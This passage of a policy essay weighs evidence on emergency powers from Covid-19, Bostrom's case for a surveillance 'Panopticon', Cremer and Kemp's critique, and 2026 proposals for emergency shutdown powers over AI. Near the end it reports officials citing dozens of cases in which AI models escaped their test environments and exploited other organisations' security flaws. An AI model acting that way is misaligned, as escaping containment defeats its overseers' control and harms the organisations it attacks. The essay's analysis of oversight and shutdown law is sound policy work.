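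They also found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when the constitution gave the executive more benefits for doing so. They conclude that governments behaved "like power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. However, in their own results, governments with more recorded infections were significantly more likely to declare an emergency. A government that wants to save lives would also respond to executive benefits in the same way as one that wants power for its own sake, because it has little reason to declare an emergency that unlocks no useful powers. Grogan (2022), in *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, notes that urgency encourages rapid action without scrutiny. If so, governments may overreach without having planned a power grab.

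The treatment of journalists is a better test of governments' motives, because arresting reporters does not help control a virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded 132 acts against the media, including arrests and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to commit them than those that had not. The only strong contrast was among autocracies, where 52% of those whose constitutions offered large emergency benefits arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered few.

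Some governments did too little. The law professors David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele call this "executive underreach" and give Jair Bolsonaro's Brazil and Donald Trump's United States as examples. Kemp mentions criticism of Britain for locking down late and of the United States for acting slowly. These failures may well have led to many deaths, but they are nearly the opposite of the stomp reflex.

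### Democratic decline and unlawful emergencies

If emergency powers tend to outlast their crises, democracy should suffer where governments declare emergencies. The best-known evidence that it does is *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. It compared an emergency to a fever because an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble and may also make the trouble worse. The main difficulty with the result is that a coup attempt or an insurgency can both prompt a declaration and damage democracy directly.

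Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016 was real, but it hardly required the stronger presidency that followed. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) recounts how President Erdoğan used a state of emergency after the coup failed to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in his own favour.

The reason for declaring an emergency seems to matter a great deal. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) studied 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and separated emergencies by cause. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with democratic losses, those declared over terrorist attacks had no effect, and those declared over natural disasters were associated with democratic gains. The model compares each country with its own average, which accounts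 for stable differences between countries better than the study of disaster deaths does. But the reported gain for natural disaster emergencies, about 0.22 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, is so large that something other than the declaration probably caused much of it.

IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because emergency measures are difficult to reverse. The two results may be compatible. Rydén and colleagues include autocracies, where a badly handled earthquake can force a regime to tolerate critics, and they look mostly at changes in the same year as the disaster. The IGCC researchers studied democracies hit by repeated disasters. We can't tell from either result what would have happened if the same governments had faced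 the same disasters without emergency powers.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined whether governments obeyed their own emergency rules. They classed 115 of 853 declarations (13%) as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded the powers it allowed or kept it going past the constitutional limit. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. A lawful emergency can still do great damage if the constitution permits too much, as Article 48 did.

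The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries with stronger rule of law. Democratic governments may have abandoned their usual restraint. Democracies may also have stricter rules, and independent courts and journalists who notice when a government breaks them.

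In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argue that courts, legislatures and regional governments did constrain national executives during the pandemic, and that fears of overreach may be exaggerated. Malawi's High Court, for example, blocked a lockdown in April 2020 after campaigners objected that the government had made no provision for the poor. The same month, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones without legislation. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of such cases also show how often executives tried to exceed their powers. Both readings can be right, since court rulings against governments support Kemp's claim about reach but weaken his claim about persistence.

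### Whether governments gave up their pandemic powers

Normal rules usually take some time to return after an emergency. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examined how quickly civil liberties and institutions recovered across 850 emergencies. Recovery took longer where a declaration gave the executive more additional power. This is probably the best general evidence for the persistence claim, although it shows slow recovery, not permanent loss. Countries whose constitutions offer the most power may also be ones that would recover slowly anyway.

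Many pandemic powers ended. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and the NHS Covid-19 app closed in April 2023. Taiwan's legislature extended its special act twice, then let it expire in June 2023. China abandoned its national travel-tracking app in December 2022. In June that year, though, officials in Zhengzhou had turned the health codes of more than a thousand bank customers red to keep them from protesting about frozen deposits.

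Hungary is the clearest case of emergency powers persisting. In May 2022, as its Covid-19 emergency was about to lapse, Viktor Orbán's government changed the constitution to allow a state of emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. It declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day and kept renewing it. In Britain, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill, which Kemp had criticised in 2021, became law in April 2022 and gave the police lasting new powers over protests.

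## Surveillance against existential risk and emergency powers over AI

Covid-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, whereas an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. A measure that would be absurd in a flood or a flu season might be justified against a threat of that size. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this idea into an argument about surveillance, which Cremer and Kemp attack.

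### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

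Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he regards that difficulty as luck.

Deterrence would fail in the imaginary world because some people would not care about being caught. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each destroyed a city, civilisation would collapse even if the police caught them all afterwards.

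Bostrom considers other remedies and finds them too weak. Secrecy would not last, because other scientists would rediscover the method. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little, and he suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. One attacker might be able to kill a million people or several billion, so devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to thousands. Halving the pool of attackers would prevent the devastation only if the number needed fell in a narrow part of that range.

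Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, his term for a state's capacity to stop, with very high reliability, any individual or small group from committing a highly illegal act. He adds strong global governance, because if a single country chose not to police its citizens, a plague released there could spread to all the others. His case for surveillance mainly concerns threats from individuals and small groups. Where a new weapon gives states an incentive to strike first, he thinks stronger domestic control could as easily increase the danger as reduce it.

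### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and software watch the officers for abuse.

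Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about US$140 per person per year. The $140 is an illustration, and he does not show that anyone could supply the tags, computing and officers at that price. The total is roughly $1.1 trillion, which was below 1% of world output in 2019 only when output is adjusted for price differences between countries.

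Errors could do much greater harm to people. Bostrom expects that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about a thousand innocent people for each plotter, and the officers would have to clear nine-tenths of them to reach Bostrom's ratio.

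Bostrom also argues that states might have to build the system before any specific danger appeared, because a blogger could spread a lethal method within hours, while the system would take years to build. A government could leave most of it switched off until a danger emerged. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use it. He thinks a careful system built in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny by forestalling a cruder one built in a crisis. This last argument assumes that frightened governments would turn to surveillance anyway, which is very like the stomp reflex.

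The scientist Michael Nielsen has explored a related idea, surveillance with provable limits, in which mathematics as well as official promises would restrict what the watchers could learn. The SecureDNA screening system already does something similar for DNA orders, using cryptography to check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to the screener. This works because the question is narrow and the list is fixed. No such list exists for identifying people who are planning a massacre, and cryptography cannot stop a government from replacing a limited system with one that has no limits.

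### Cremer and Kemp's reply

Cremer and Kemp base their reply on response risk, the danger created by measures taken against another danger. They note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already includes it in its assessments. In a section named after the stomp reflex, they argue that the greater the feared loss, the easier it is to justify extreme powers. They call existential risk "the perfect excuse" for a stomp because no loss is greater than extinction.

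They think the danger is worse when researchers define existential risk as the loss of a vast and valuable future, because almost any sacrifice today looks small beside trillions of future lives. They do not accuse these researchers of wanting tyranny, but they write that Stalin used communism to justify dictatorship even though Marx had not intended it. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raise a similar concern in *Existential security* (2023), drawing on research into how governments use the language of security. They warn that treating humanity's survival as a security problem could legitimise exceptional measures and concentrate power globally.

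Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is unfair. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". But they have a point about how such ideas spread. His paper opens with a box of policy implications, where he writes that a general defence against inventions of this type would need worldwide real-time surveillance. A minister who read only the box would miss most of his reservations. He also recommends much milder measures there, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored firms.

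Their best argument is that those who control surveillance often also create the hazards, namely military-industrial complexes, large technology firms and powerful states. This extends Kemp's earlier complaint about the Stalker Complex. A camera around every citizen's neck would do little to restrain a defence ministry with a secret weapons programme. The argument is strong for nuclear weapons and advanced AI, but weaker for Bostrom's main example, in which the danger comes from thousands of unknown individuals.

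Cremer and Kemp also complain that Bostrom dismisses discontinuing "certain technological developments" as "hardly realistic". They misread him, because he applies those words to stopping all technological development. He thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research, and he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers. They do disagree with him about how much selective restraint can achieve. Bostrom thinks it cannot protect civilisation permanently, because missing one dangerous invention could be enough to devastate it. Cremer and Kemp think researchers have barely examined bans and moratoria, and they see no good reason to believe that slowing some technologies while speeding up others would be easier.

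Their historical example is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to extend the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. In 1976 states agreed a convention against such methods, which seems to have curtailed further research. But states would probably find it much easier to give up a weapon of doubtful military value than one that would win a war.

They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposals to reduce existential risk and ordinary citizens to decide whether to approve them, partly because they expect the public to reject extreme measures. They cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons. But people answer such surveys in calm times, and Bostrom may well be right that a public that had just watched several cities burn would demand a Panopticon. In that case, requiring democratic approval would not prevent a stomp,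 although regular votes afterwards could help end it.

### Whether a ban would need surveillance

A ban also needs a way to catch those who break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. So anyone who prefers bans to surveillance has to say how much monitoring a ban would require, and of whom.

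How much surveillance is needed depends on what it takes to build the technology. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and large facilities, so inspectors can watch a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone. Training the most advanced AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which also makes the developers fairly easy to find. By contrast, a ban on bombs made of glass and batteries would need police in every home and would look much like the Panopticon.

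This supports Cremer and Kemp's preference for acting early, while a technology is still expensive and few people can use it. It also means that enforcing the same ban would require watching far more people if better methods let them build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. A moratorium could give time to develop defences, but it would not remove Bostrom's problem if the technology kept getting cheaper elsewhere.

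### Applying the evidence to deadlier threats

Cremer and Kemp cite the poor record of mass surveillance against terrorism as evidence against the Panopticon. Official reviewers did find the bulk collection of American phone records almost useless, though they valued a more targeted programme. But that failure is weak evidence about whether a freedom tag would work, because phone records show only who called whom, while the tag would film someone assembling a weapon.

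A surveillance programme that stopped one plot in fifty would probably waste money against ordinary terrorism, but it could be worthwhile if each plot might kill a hundred million people. A complete defence, however, would have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99% of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. No surveillance programme has come close to that reliability, which is a serious objection to Bostrom's proposal even if one accepts his premises.

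The evidence from Covid-19 and natural disasters is even less relevant to prevention, because it concerns what governments did once the harm had begun. The study of disaster deaths also did not measure the powers governments used. Kemp's points about public trust would matter more if prevention failed. If someone released an engineered virus, authorities would need people to report symptoms, follow advice and help their neighbours, and years of constant surveillance might have made people less willing to do so.

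### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a surveillance system lowers the chance of devastation by 6 percentage points but adds a 10% chance of entrenched tyranny. If we judge tyranny to be half as bad as devastation, the added risk is equivalent to 5 percentage points of devastation risk, so the system is narrowly worth building. If the added chance of tyranny is 15%, the equivalent is 7.5 points and the system does more harm than good. The benefit and harm are equal at 12%.

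Nobody can estimate the risk of tyranny accurately enough to distinguish 10% from 15%. Cremer and Kemp distrust such calculations for this reason, and because people's values can be hidden in the numbers they choose. Someone who thought permanent tyranny nearly as bad as devastation would reject the surveillance system even at 10%. Bostrom could reply that the system should be compared with what would happen without it. If a frightened government would later build a worse system, building a careful one now might add only 2 or 3 points to the risk of tyranny, or even reduce it. These figures are guesses, even when informed by the history of emergency powers.

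### Emergency shutdown powers over AI

In November 2026, officials in California and members of Congress proposed new emergency powers over AI, none of which is law yet. The danger they address is less speculative than kitchen-table nuclear bombs. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped their developers' test environments and exploited security flaws in other organisations' systems.

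California's recommendations would let the state order an AI model shut down immediately in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models and undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

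These powers would bind companies rather than citizens, but the governor's summary gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official who would hold it. The state could use the power in "an emergency", and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the targets as systems that officials "deem dangerous". The summary includes neither an end date for an order nor a court or other body to review it. Newsom's Covid-19 state of emergency in California, which lasted from March 2020 to February 2023, suggests that an end date matters.

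In Congress, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published by Bureau of AI, reports that the Act would create a targeted power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That trigger is narrower than "an emergency" but still requires judgement. The power would again fall on AI developers, though Bureau of AI does not say who would hold it, when it would expire or who would review its use. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses. It would strengthen routine oversight, and Bureau of AI does not list it among the proposals with emergency authority.

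Writing a precise trigger for emergency powers is difficult. Bureau of AI advises companies to base their escalation rules on observable signals, such as a model acting outside its test environment. A law that used this signal alone would already have allowed dozens of shutdowns, most of them probably unnecessary, but officials who had to wait for proof of imminent catastrophe might act too late. One compromise would be to let officials act on a broad trigger for a few days and require court approval for anything longer.

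The British government has rejected an AI "kill switch", so not every government accepts a new power when offered one. But British ministers already have a broad power to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, and these could probably cover a dangerous AI system. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. These limits are much clearer than any in the American summaries.

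Kevin Frazier (2026) had warned in October, in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* for the Cato Institute, that fears about AI could normalise emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". His concern is very like Kemp's, applied to AI. But drafting an emergency power in advance is quite different from using one before there is an emergency, when an official may be inventing a crisis. Drafting early gives legislators time to define the trigger, the time limit and the right of appeal, which they would probably neglect in a panic. The November proposals will meet Frazier's concern only if the final laws contain such limits.

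A mistaken shutdown would also do less lasting harm than a Panopticon. It could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, but a court could let the company switch it back on. Political abuse is more worrying, because a governor or president could threaten to shut down a company that had displeased him. Enforcement would become more intrusive if people had already downloaded the model, because the state would have to search private computers.

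### Kemp's position on regulating AI

Kemp's argument is compatible with regulating AI developers. Cremer and Kemp criticise the philosopher Toby Ord for recommending research into safe advanced AI rather than delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development. They suggest moratoria and transparency measures. A cap on recursive self-improvement is much closer to the policies they want than to those they fear, because it would restrain powerful companies without monitoring the public.

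Their argument does apply to how a government enforces such a cap. If officials could impose it in secret, extend it indefinitely and exempt their own military projects, the cap would strengthen the state without removing the danger. A close partnership between a security agency and a few licensed AI companies could also create a new version of the Stalker Complex. Independent testing helps only if the testers can choose what to examine and publish what they find.

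Kemp returned to the concentration of power in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. He uses "Goliath" for a society built on hierarchies in which some people dominate others. In his account, the first Goliaths grew where rulers could seize stored grain and monopolise weapons, and where their subjects could not easily leave. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would make escape almost impossible, which gives him another reason to oppose it. He still favours citizens' assemblies and juries, and would use them to oversee corporations as well as governments. A jury could help decide in advance when the state may shut down an AI model, but it would probably be too slow to give the order.
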